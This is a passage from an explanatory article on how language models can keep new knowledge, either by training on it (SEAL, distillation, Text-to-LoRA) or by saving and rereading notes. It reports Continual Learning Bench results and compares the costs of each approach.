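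SEAL's questions mostly test recall of facts, and in the chatbot experiment, recall was easier than action. A model could presumably learn to state Markovnikov's rule this way and still apply it badly. In a second SEAL experiment, a small Llama model chose how to train itself on demonstrations of visual puzzles, and 72.5% of its attempts succeeded, compared with 20% before the outer loop trained it. But that experiment involved no descriptions and used only eight test puzzles, which the researchers picked because the model could solve them with the right training.

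Zweiger and colleagues also gave the model one passage after another, updating the weights each time. Its scores on earlier passages gradually declined, though they did not collapse. SEAL had no mechanism to prevent this. Mixing old passages into each update might help, but that would require storing them.

### Saving notes and rereading them

A system can keep what it learns without changing the model's weights by saving text outside the model. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such systems improve over a series of related problems. (It is a separate benchmark from CL-bench.) In one of its six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure labels. A column called "vrf" shows whether a purchase was verified, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. An agent that remembers such details needs fewer searches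 later. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of the agent's knowledge becomes wrong.

The benchmark compares each system with a version of itself that starts afresh on every problem. It expresses the gain as a share of the possible improvement, as Li and colleagues did for skills. The next table shows the gains from the June paper and from Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard in late 2026, with the average cost of a run.

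| System | Gain, June | Gain, leaderboard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, own notes | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 (automatic search of saved memories) | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4, own notes | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |
| GPT-5.4, ACE (a playbook updated after each problem) | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |

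Keeping the full history in the context worked better than having the model write notes. With GPT-5.4, the gain from Mem0, a dedicated memory system, was at least as large as the gain from full history, so Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that full history also beats such systems is too strong in Mem0's case. The margins of error are wide, and GPT-5.4's gain from its own notes doubled between the two sets of results, so small differences are weak evidence.

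Agents often held on to early, incorrect beliefs despite feedback, or drew too much from the latest problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with notes, however, kept the most useful knowledge when conditions changed, although it was slower to pick up new information. The content of the notes also matters. Ye and colleagues found that giving a model its old solutions to maths problems lowered its accuracy from 75.1% to 70.5%, while giving it general lessons drawn from such solutions raised accuracy to 77.4%.

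The benchmark gives a system no description of what it has to learn, and none of the systems tested so far changes its weights, so the results can't show whether rereading a chapter works better than training on it. A chapter is also easier to save than experience, because its author has already selected and organised the material. The remaining difficulty is using that material, as on CL-bench.

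The costs fall at different times:

| Method | To add a new text | For each later question |
|---|---|---|
| Training on paraphrases | Write hundreds of versions of each fact, then train | Nothing extra |
| Context distillation with SIEVE | Generate and answer up to 16,000 questions, then train on eight specialised processors | Nothing extra |
| Text-to-LoRA | One pass through a hypernetwork that has already trained on hundreds of tasks | Load the right adapter |
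| SEAL | Write implications and train on them | Nothing extra |
| Rereading | Save the text | Process the text again |

Before SEAL can be applied to new text, its outer loop needs passages with questions and answers, and each trial update takes 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds with 50 passages and five attempts at each would take four to six hours if the updates ran one after another. Rereading a document of 10,400 tokens, the average on CL-bench, for 1,000 questions means processing 10.4 million tokens, though caching intermediate results can reduce the work. For a chapter that a user needs only a few times, rereading almost certainly takes less computation than distillation. Distillation makes more sense for instructions that thousands of users need every day.

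Saved text is also easier to correct, because someone can add a missing exception and the model will have it for the next question. To correct a distilled model, a developer would have to generate new questions, train again and check that nothing else had changed. *vSFT* points out that a hypernetwork can offer some of the benefits of both approaches, since people can store and edit the description in ordinary language and generate the adapter only when they need it.
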